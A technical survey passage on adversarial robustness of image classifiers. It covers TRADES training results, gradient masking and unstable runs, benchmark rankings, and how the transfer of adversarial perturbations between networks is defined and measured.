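The leaderboard's own labels for the PGD rows are "FGSM-20" and "FGSM-1,000", but the command for FGSM-20 runs a PGD script.

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps broke only 18 more images. Attacks with a different objective broke many more than 20-step PGD did. FAB broke 317 more, and MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn, broke 354 more. Checking the 2019 figure by running PGD for longer would therefore have revealed almost no error.

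Since October 2019, the best new attack has lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points, or 15 images, and no entry has lowered it since December 2020, so the true robust accuracy is probably not far below 53%. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust error of 46.9% consists of 15.1% natural error and 31.8% boundary error. An attacker can change the answer on about three of every eight images that the network classifies correctly.

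A certificate gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues also combined TRADES with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The resulting classifier had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, and a natural accuracy of 78.7%.

### Why some early attacks left accuracy above 81%

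Two well-known attacks among the initial entries barely affected the network. Its accuracy was 81.24% under C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and 81.58% under L-BFGS, named after the optimisation algorithm it uses. From these results alone, a reader might conclude that an attacker can lower the natural accuracy by fewer than four percentage points.

PGD with 20 steps had already found harmful perturbations for more than a quarter of the test set. Those perturbations still exist when a different attack misses them, so that attack's results are almost no evidence of robustness.

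The misses are probably due to a mismatch of norms. C&W and L-BFGS usually minimise the l2 length of a perturbation, while the leaderboard limits the largest change to any pixel value (the l-infinity norm). Changing one value by 0.3 has the same l2 length as changing 100 values by 0.03 each. An l2 search does not favour the second option, but only that one fits within the leaderboard's limit of 0.031. The leaderboard lists another attack, DeepFool, in both norms, and accuracy was 61.38% under the l-infinity version and 81.55% under the l2 version.

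Bartoldson and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps on the C&W loss within an l-infinity budget and report accuracies that tend to be only about one point above AutoAttack's, so the loss itself is not weak. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also runs C&W under an l-infinity limit. An accuracy labelled "C&W" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the norm.

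### Identical settings, different random seeds

The released network comes from a single training run. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained many networks with TRADES and found that some only looked robust. Their main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They set beta to 3, the batch size to 256, the perturbation budget to 8/255 and the learning rate, which scales each weight update, to 0.1. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they measured accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD, and they kept the highest-scoring version of the network.

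Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

| | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher natural accuracy and higher PGD accuracy, so a researcher with only those two measurements would choose it. But it is about half as robust as the other network under AutoAttack. The common practice of selecting networks by PGD accuracy can therefore favour defective ones.

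Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. The number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| Beta | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
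| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The risk of instability is greatest when beta is low, and small batches and high learning rates increase it. Even when the learning rate was lowered during training, as most researchers do, all three runs with a beta of 1 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the six runs with a beta of 3 or 6 was unstable under the same schedule.

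How often runs are unstable also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 256, Li and colleagues found that one of six runs was unstable at a beta of 1 and none of twelve at higher betas. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, five of six runs were unstable at a beta of 1 or 3, but none of three at a beta of 6.

These counts give little reason to doubt the robustness of the released CIFAR-10 network, which used a beta of 6 and has been tested directly with AutoAttack. They cast more doubt on PGD-only results at low beta. Zhang and colleagues' sweep over beta on CIFAR-10 used only PGD, so its results for a beta of 1 or less could overstate robustness.

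### Evidence of gradient masking

Li and colleagues attribute the false robustness to gradient masking. Their simplest evidence comes from Square Attack, which uses no gradients. In the regular run it was the weakest of AutoAttack's four components, as expected for an attack with less information. In the unstable run it was by far the strongest, and accuracy under it was more than 16 points lower than under PGD. Harmful perturbations were plentiful, but PGD did not find them by following the gradients.

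The released MNIST model shows a milder version of this pattern. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy is 95.60% under 1,000-step PGD and 92.58% under Square Attack. The best attack on the leaderboard lowers accuracy to 92.46%, misclassifying only 12 more images than Square Attack.

Li and colleagues also measured whether PGD had finished its job when it stopped. Let $x^0$ be the original image, $x^k$ the image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

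$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g \rangle$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear around $x^k$. Take an image with two pixel values, a budget of 0.03, and final slopes of 2 and −1. If PGD has raised the first value and lowered the second by the full 0.03, FOSC is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, and the search has converged. If PGD has raised both, FOSC is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, so the attack stopped short of a better perturbation.

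In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply partway through training, and in the same epoch the directions of successive PGD steps became much less consistent with one another. PGD accuracy barely moved, so it alone would not have revealed the change. Plots of the loss around an image are consistent with this, showing a smooth surface for the regular network and a jagged one for the unstable network. On a jagged surface, the local slope is a poor guide to where the loss is high.

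### The proposed cause and a remedy

During training, TRADES searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output. Li and colleagues propose that the network can overfit to this search, so that gradient-based searches no longer find large changes in output even though perturbations within the budget can still cause them.

In one unstable run that was traced closely, accuracy on the perturbed training images suddenly rose to match accuracy on the clean ones, and in some epochs exceeded it. Perturbations chosen to disrupt the network's output were apparently helping it classify the images. In the epoch where the instability began, the weight gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

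This trace comes from a single run, and a substitution experiment provides better evidence. Li and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but replaced its search with ordinary PGD against the correct label. The instability almost disappeared, and accuracy averaged 24.2% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack. Natural accuracy fell to 50.3%, from 53.4% in regular TRADES runs. Since the divergence penalty was still in place, the result suggests that the label-free search is necessary for the problem to occur. It does not explain why the problem is more common when that penalty has a smaller weight.

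Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. In one, FOSC dropped to nearly zero in the same epoch as a slight dip in accuracy on clean training images. Li and colleagues suspect that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region. To imitate this, they compute FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, while natural accuracy was about half a point lower than in regular runs.

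Adversarial weight perturbation, a more general smoothing method, trains a network to keep its loss low under small harmful changes to its weights. Adding it did not reduce instability at a beta of 3, where all ten runs were unstable, compared with seven of ten without it.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for multi-class tasks unless they apply the remedy. That seems too strong for CIFAR-10 at a beta of 6, where they found no unstable runs. It is fair for tasks with many classes and a low beta, at least when PGD is the only test. Running Square Attack alongside PGD is a simpler precaution, and it would have exposed every run they counted as unstable, because their definition of instability depends on comparing results from the two attacks.

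### Consequences for transfer experiments

A transfer attack cannot fool a model on more images than the best possible white-box attack with the same perturbation budget. If transferred or gradient-free perturbations cause more misclassifications than PGD does using the target model's own gradients, PGD has failed to find some adversarial examples within the budget, and gradient masking is the first explanation to check.

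The unstable CIFAR-100 network has 28.72% accuracy under white-box PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack. If perturbations from another model reduced its accuracy to 20%, the transfer attack would look surprisingly strong next to PGD because PGD is a poor baseline here. The transfer attack would still be much weaker than AutoAttack, which attacks the network directly.

Gradient masking could also distort transfer results when the source network has it. A transfer attack follows the source's gradients, and if those gradients don't produce perturbations that fool the source, they seem unlikely to produce good ones for other networks. Li and colleagues did not measure transfer, so this is only a plausible risk, but it is a reason to check a TRADES source with AutoAttack before drawing conclusions about TRADES from how well its perturbations transfer.

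AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a type of defence that gives every real class a "dummy" twin and counts a prediction of the twin as correct. AutoAttack perturbs an image to move it out of its true class, and the easiest perturbation moves it into the twin, which still counts as correct. On CIFAR-10, an attack that avoided both classes cut the measured robust accuracy of one such defence from 58.61% to 29.52%. TRADES networks have no dummy classes, so this failure does not affect them.

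### Where TRADES stands now

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, so that it can show the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy. The released TRADES network ranks 64th of the 76 CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's downloadable collection for the l-infinity budget of 8/255. A standard network ranks last, with 94.78% natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

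The record is 73.71%, more than 20 points above the released TRADES network, and Bartoldson and colleagues set it in 2024. Models by Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2023) help to show where the improvement came from:

| Model | Added training images | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
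| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Extra data seems to account for most of the gain. Adding images raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 by 8.7 points. Wang and colleagues' network of the same size scores 13.6 points higher than Gowal and colleagues' version without added data. That difference is about two-thirds of the gap between the released TRADES network and the record. Other parts of the training also changed between 2020 and 2023, so data may not account for all 13.6 points.

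Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data. Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by moving from a WideResNet-34-20 to a 70-16 without extra images, while Wang and colleagues gained 3.4 points by moving from a 28-10 to a 70-16 with generated images. Generated data also makes small networks competitive. A PreActResNet-18 from a 2021 paper by Gowal and colleagues reaches 58.50% with about 11 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the released TRADES network has.

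Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how the loss depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They concluded that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for Wang's network, which has 267 million. Bartoldson and colleagues' record result used 500 million training samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

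Bartoldson and colleagues trained the record network with the TRADES loss, following Wang and colleagues' method, with beta set to 5 and a ten-step search. The models ranked first, third and fifth on CIFAR-10 were therefore all trained with this loss. The second-placed model is a version of the record network modified after training by *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The fourth-placed model changes the architecture of Wang and colleagues' network. The difference between 53% and 74% is thus mostly due to better use of TRADES rather than a different loss.

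*MeanSparse* originally reported a score of 75.28%, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still gives that figure as the best on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues now list 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. They give no reason for the change in their table, but the lower figure is safer to use.

On ImageNet, Swin-L, a large transformer, has the highest robust accuracy in the collection at 59.68%, with 78.62% natural accuracy. These figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has far more classes and the perturbation budget is half as large. The tables do not list training losses, so they do not show whether TRADES has the same leading role on ImageNet.

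The best networks also lose much less natural accuracy than TRADES originally did. The released model is almost ten points below the standard network in the same collection, while the record model is only 1.1 points below it, although the architectures differ. This fits the view that limited data causes much of the trade-off. But the record model is not typical. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points.

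Bunzel's list of 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget contains none published after 2024, so the ranking may not include newer methods. Adversarial training in general is still widely used. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most reliable empirical defences in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. *PRBench* (2025), a newer robustness benchmark, includes TRADES and PGD training among its baselines.

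## What it means for a perturbation to transfer

A perturbation transfers when an attacker computes it on one network and it misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues, who gave the first evidence, found that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial examples also misled networks with different numbers of layers or different initial weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate images. This definition leaves open whether to count images that the target already misclassified without the perturbation, or images on which the perturbation failed to mislead its source network. That choice can more than double the reported transfer rate.

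### The per-image definition

Let $F$ be the source model, $G$ the target model, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ a perturbation within the budget, computed on $F$. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, a study of what makes a good source model, define transfer for a single image:

$$T(F,G,x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,F(x)=G(x)=y,\;\; F(x+\delta)\neq y,\;\; G(x+\delta)\neq y\,\big]$$

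The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Both models must classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly, but they need not make the same mistake. If the source classifies a perturbed image of a cat as a dog and the target classifies it as a frog, the perturbation has transferred. The definition comes from *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses.

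Researchers also commonly use a looser measure. They perturb every test image using the source, then report the target's accuracy or error rate on the perturbed images. This requires only the target's predictions, and it describes what a user of the target would experience. But it doesn't account for whether the target classified the original image correctly or whether the perturbation fooled the source.

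### One experiment measured several ways

In a hypothetical experiment on 1,000 images, the target labels 900 correctly when they are clean and 640 when they are perturbed, and no perturbation turns a wrong label into a right one. On 850 of the clean images, both models are correct. The perturbations make the source mislabel 800 of those 850, and the target also mislabels 230 of those 800 when they are perturbed.

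| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer accuracy | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Error rate | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Accuracy drop | 90% − 64% | 26 points |
| Relative loss | 260 / 900 | 28.9% |
| Strict transfers, out of all images | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |
| Strict transfers, out of images both models got right | 230 / 850 | 27.1% |
| Strict transfers, out of those that also fooled the source | 230 / 800 | 28.75% |

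Of the 360 errors, the target makes 100 even without the perturbation, and the other 260 are new. Of the new errors, 230 meet the strict definition. In the remaining 30 cases, the source either misclassified the clean image or still classified the perturbed image correctly.

The accuracy drop is a net figure. If the perturbations had corrected ten of the target's mistakes but caused 270 new ones, the target would still have classified 640 images correctly, and the drop would still be 26 points.

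*TRS* averages the per-image definition over all images, which gives 23% here. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, prefer the conditional rate, 28.75%, because the average over all images also depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works on the source. The 23% is the product of the share of images that both models get right (85%), the share of those on which the attack fools the source (94.1%), and the share of those that also fool the target (28.75%). If a weaker attack had fooled the source on only 400 images, and the target on 115 of those, the average over all images would halve to 11.5%, but the conditional rate would still be 28.75%.

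Requiring the perturbation to fool the source is a problem when the source is robust. AutoAttack newly fools the released TRADES network on only about 32% of images, so the strict average over all images could be no higher than that, even if every perturbed image fooled the target. The conditional rate avoids this ceiling by discarding the images on which the attack fails to fool the source, but different sources are then scored on different images. The relative loss seems fairer for comparing sources because its denominator is the same 900 images for every source.

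Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They made perturbations of up to 16/255 on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and tested them on a second, separately trained copy. They reported a transfer rate and an error rate, each from 1,000 images. The transfer rate includes only images that the source classified correctly when clean and misclassified when perturbed. It does not require the target to have classified the clean image correctly, so it is slightly looser than the conditional rate in *LOTOS*. The error rate includes every image.

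| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 56% | 52% |
| Many steps towards the class the source finds least likely | 13% | 32% |

The one-step attack does more than four times as well as the iterative one by transfer rate, but only about 1.6 times as well by error rate. Inception v3, the target, misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the iterative attack's 32% error rate is only some ten points above the rate with no attack. The one-step attack often fails on the source model, and the transfer rate excludes those failures, which makes it higher than the attack's error rate.

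The transfer rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who tests each perturbed image on the source classifier and sends only those that fool it, while the error rate is relevant for one who perturbs every available image and hopes for as many mistakes as possible.

Any such rate should also be reported with its perturbation budget. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, but the number that transferred rose by more than 20%.

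Using only images that every model classifies correctly removes most of the ambiguity, because the error rate, the accuracy drop and the relative loss are equal when natural accuracy is 100%. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks on 100 such images. They considered it less meaningful to study transfer between models that cannot classify the original image correctly.

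Using only images that all five networks classify correctly biases the sample, since these images are probably easier than average. This could matter a good deal because transfer depends heavily on the image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested 100 different adversarial versions of each of 1,000 MNIST images on 100 target models. The share of targets that an adversarial image fooled varied far more between original images than among versions of the same image.

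### Targeted transfer

For a targeted attack that aims at the wrong label $y_t$, the definition in *TRS* becomes

$$T(F,G,x,y_t) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,F(x)=G(x)=y,\;\; F(x+\delta)=G(x+\delta)=y_t\,\big]$$

Targeted transfer is much stricter than untargeted transfer. An untargeted perturbation only has to push the image out of the target model's region for the correct class and into any neighbouring one. A targeted perturbation has to push it into the region for a particular class, which may lie in different directions from the image in the two models. Each image has nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet, so a target model that made mistakes at random would rarely output the attacker's chosen label.

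On CIFAR-10, with a standard source model and a perturbation budget of 8/255, Zhang, Hu and colleagues' untargeted attack succeeded on 71% to 93% of images across four target models, and their targeted attack succeeded on 33% to 69%. These rates are far above chance, so some information about the label carries over on this dataset. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made with existing methods almost never transferred with their target labels. A large proportion transferred only when they attacked several source models at once.

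This can be reconciled with an earlier observation by Goodfellow and colleagues that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong class. An untargeted attack can end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and that class may well be the same for two models trained on the same images. Liu and colleagues chose target labels far in meaning from the correct ones, so there is less reason to expect two models to give the same one.

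### Cases that test the definition

If the target already misclassifies the clean image, the strict definition gives 0 regardless of the target's prediction on the perturbed image. This seems right, because the perturbation didn't cause the mistake. The error rate counts such mistakes as successes, so it is 36% in the invented experiment, although the attack caused mistakes on only 26% of the images.

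If random noise makes both models wrong about an image they had both labelled correctly, it satisfies every condition inside the brackets. Only the accompanying statement that the attacker computed $\delta$ on $F$ excludes it. *TRS* notes that the conditions themselves do not require this. A transfer experiment therefore needs a control that tests the target on the same images with random noise of the same size.

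A suitable form of noise is $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(n)$, where each entry of $n$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Kurakin and colleagues used it in their training experiments as a random counterpart to the gradient-sign step. It moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, so before any clipping to valid pixel values it is at least as large as any permitted perturbation in both the l-infinity and l2 norms. Suppose this noise made the target misclassify about 20 of the 900 images in the invented experiment. Noise alone could then account for about two of the 26 percentage points, and the other 24 would be evidence that the computed direction matters.

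The control result is usually small, consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of noise and adversarial perturbations on MNIST. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) describes experiments in which ordinary images kept their label under rather large random noise, while a little noise often returned an adversarial image to its original class. The control is still worth running on each target, especially at large budgets such as 16/255, because networks may differ in their sensitivity to noise.

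Two copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds count as two models, because their weights differ and they can disagree. If their weights were identical, the attack would be a white-box attack. A shared architecture does not guarantee transfer. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 with different random seeds and different orders of training images. Ordinary iterative perturbations made on the first copy had a transfer rate of 46% to the second, compared with 33% to Inception v4, a different architecture.

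Even this partial agreement comes from training. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that perturbations computed for the same image on two untrained networks with random weights tend to be perpendicular. Transfer between similar networks also matters outside security. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) studies a method for making a network forget part of its training data. The method's success depends on two factors, one of which is how well adversarial examples transfer from the original network to one retrained without that data.

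Transfer can also work much better in one direction than in the other. In Liu and colleagues' tests, perturbations made on ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with 11% accuracy, while perturbations of almost the same average size made on GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 with 39%. With only 100 images, each figure could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain a gap of 28. The definition allows this asymmetry because swapping $F$ and $G$ also changes $\delta$. A claim that two models "transfer to each other" therefore needs a measurement in each direction. Small asymmetries deserve less weight. The rates between Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception v3 were 46% one way and 41% the other, a difference that could be chance.

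The definition also assumes that the two models share a set of labels. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose labels differ greatly from ImageNet's. The condition $G(x)=y$ does not literally apply there, so a person has to judge whether the service's answer fits the picture.

### Transfer learning and universal perturbations

Transfer learning means reusing a trained network's weights for a new task, usually by training the network a little further on new data. In adversarial transfer, an altered image carries over to the target network, whose weights do not change.

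Transfer learning and adversarial transfer can appear in the same experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used transfer learning to make their classifiers for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet. They then studied adversarial transfer by computing perturbations on one of these classifiers and testing them on others.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads a model on most images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a universal attack by this independence from the input. A perturbation transfers if it also misleads a model it was not computed on. If a perturbation was computed to mislead one network on a picture of a cat, adding it to a picture of a truck and showing the result to the same network tests universality, while showing the perturbed cat to a second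 network tests transfer.

A single perturbation can work on many images and also transfer between models. Liu and colleagues cite work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others which found universal perturbations that also worked across ImageNet models, and *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) describes them as universal across images and models. But the ordinary transfer attack computes a new perturbation for each image, so its success is not evidence that any single perturbation works on many images.

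### How current benchmarks measure transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than one hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-type images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The source model was a ResNet-50 unless a method needed a different one. The targets included convolutional networks, transformers and five defences, one of them an adversarially trained network.

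Their "attack success rate" for untargeted attacks is the share of all adversarial images that the target labels wrongly. In the invented experiment it would be 36%. The formula includes images that the target already got wrong, so each target's ordinary mistakes set a minimum for its rate. This probably explains why basic iterative PGD-style perturbations succeed on 7.5% of images against one transformer but on 39.7% against the adversarially trained network, and why many stronger attacks raise the second figure by only a point or two. When the attacks aim at a chosen label, which an ordinary mistake would rarely produce, the success rate against the same network is 0.3% or less for all but one method.

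The averages in the benchmark's main tables also include the source model, to which the attack has white-box access. The same basic iterative attack averages 27.7% over all 13 models but 21.7% over the 12 other than the source. The one-step attack is weaker on the source, so excluding the source lowers its average less, from 30.3% to 28.7%. Counting only transfer therefore widens the one-step attack's lead from 2.6 to 7.0 points.

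Wang, Ge and colleagues also recommend saving adversarial images in a standard format such as PNG before testing them. Many experiments keep the perturbed pixels as unrounded decimals, but an image file stores whole brightness levels. Saving the file rounds away a change of 0.4 of a level, so a perturbation that relies on such changes may succeed in the experiment and fail when an attacker sends the picture.

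## Measured transfer from TRADES and other robust models

### TRADES networks as sources

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* itself contains the most direct measurement of transfer from a TRADES network. The experiment used three WideResNet-34-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The standard network had 95.29% natural accuracy, the one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had 85.49%, and the TRADES network had 88.64%. The TRADES network was trained with beta set to 1, so it is less robust than the released model. The attack took 20 PGD steps on the source network, with a step size of 0.003 and a perturbation budget of 0.031.

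| Target | Natural accuracy | Source | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 85.49% | Standard | 84.39% |
| Mądry | 85.49% | TRADES | 66.00% |
| TRADES | 88.64% | Standard | 87.60% |
| TRADES | 88.64% | Mądry | 70.14% |

Perturbations from the standard network barely affected either robust target. Replacing the standard source with a robust one lowered the Mądry target's accuracy by another 18.4 points and the TRADES target's by another 17.5. The experiment had no standard target and never tested the TRADES and Mądry sources on the same target, so the results do not show which training method makes the stronger source.

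Transfer from the Mądry network was still much weaker than a direct attack. White-box PGD with the same 20 steps reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 49.14%, so the transferred perturbations caused a little under half as many new errors as the direct attack.

The appendix also reports the attack on the TRADES target with a single gradient-sign step. Accuracy was 86.84% with the standard source and 71.52% with the Mądry source. Using 20 steps instead of one lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points with the Mądry source and raised it slightly with the standard source. Kurakin and colleagues had found that one-step perturbations transferred comparatively well between standard ImageNet networks.

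The paper also lists an average cross-entropy for each pairing, which ranks the four pairings in the same order as the accuracies. However, the absolute values don't fit the accuracies. A network gives the correct class of a misclassified image a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy for that image is at least 0.69. A network that gets 34% of images wrong must therefore have an average cross-entropy of at least 0.23, but the paper lists 0.125. The authors probably scaled the losses in some way, so only the order is informative.

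The advantage of a robust source on CIFAR-10 did not extend to MNIST. With 40 steps and a budget of 0.3, the choice of source made almost no difference. The Mądry target kept 97.43% accuracy against a standard source and 97.38% against a TRADES source, while the TRADES target kept 97.63% against the standard source and 97.66% against the Mądry source. With a one-step attack, the robust source was weaker, leaving 98.44% accuracy compared with 97.75% for the standard source.

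### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

TRADES networks also served as sources in a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules and the winning entries. The task was to classify 64×64 images into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and there were separate tracks for robust models, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. With no fixed perturbation budget, each attack searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that would succeed. Its score was the median perturbation size over the test images and the five best defences. For each test image, an attack could query the target model up to 1,000 times but received only the predicted labels.

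Zhang's team won the robust model track with a weighted combination of three TRADES networks: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152. They report that it placed first among 1,995 submissions and that the mean perturbation needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

The same team won the targeted attack track. They trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 with TRADES and averaged their output scores to make one source model. For each image, they computed three candidate perturbations on this source, using PGD, a one-step attack and DeepFool. They tried the candidates on the target and kept the smallest that worked. A similar entry with a single TRADES-trained ResNet-34 as the source came third in the untargeted track.

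TRADES sources succeeded here under competitive conditions, but the result is weak evidence about the training method. The attack used queries to choose among its candidates, so it was not a pure transfer attack. Under the scoring rule, its five targets included the team's own TRADES defence, which also contained a ResNet-152. The entries also differed in much more than their sources. For example, the runner-up in the targeted track took its gradients from two baseline networks the organisers supplied and refined the perturbation with a guided random search.

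Two of the teams' observations are more useful than the rankings. Zhang's team found that balancing natural accuracy against robust accuracy in the source model improved transfer, though they gave no figures. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, found that adversarially trained sources transferred better. In their example, they reached the decision boundary of an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 with a much smaller perturbation when they followed the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 than when they followed that of an ordinary ResNet-101. Their entry nevertheless used both kinds of source and kept whichever perturbation worked best on each image.

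### Sources of graded robustness

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested how much robustness is best in a source model. They compared ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed in the l2 budget used for adversarial training, from 0 (a standard network) to 5. For adversarial training, they used Mądry and colleagues' method, not TRADES.

The smaller budgets in this range are tiny. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 pixel values, so an l2 budget of 0.1 allows an average change of less than a tenth of one brightness level per value. The attack's budget was 16/255 in the l-infinity norm. A perturbation that changes every value by that amount has an l2 length of about 24, roughly 240 times the training budget of 0.1.

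Springer and colleagues chose 1,000 images, each from a different class, and assigned every image a random wrong class as the attacker's target. They ran 300 steps of an iterative attack with momentum, random resizing of the image and smoothing of the gradient. The table shows success rates for a loss that raises the raw score of the assigned class:

| Target | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
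|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks. ViT is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP learned to match images with captions and classifies an image by finding the class name that fits best. All five are standard models in the sense used here.

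A slightly robust source did better than a standard one against every target. The gain was largest in percentage points against ResNet-50 V2 and largest in proportion against ViT and CLIP, where the standard source had almost no success. As the training budget rose from 0.1 to 1, making the source more robust, success fell against the convolutional networks but kept rising against the two transformers. Against DenseNet-121, it fell below the standard source's rate. Springer and colleagues found that transfer to standard networks continued to decline at budgets above 1.

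The best degree of robustness also depends on the attack's loss function. With ordinary cross-entropy, the source trained with a budget of 1 beat the one trained with a budget of 0.1 on eight of the ten targets in the main comparison, including VGG16 (69.3% against 59.4%). A budget of 0.1 is therefore not always best for convolutional targets.

Slightly robust sources still did better than standard ones when Springer and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, not just the target class. They used the same perturbed images for this count, so it does not measure how well an attack designed to be untargeted would transfer. They found the same pattern, though weaker, on CIFAR-10.

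Springer and colleagues attacked networks adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3. Targeted perturbations from standard source networks did not transfer to them, even though the perturbations were much larger than those used to train the targets. The attacks succeeded substantially more often as the source networks became more robust.

### Transfer to robust targets

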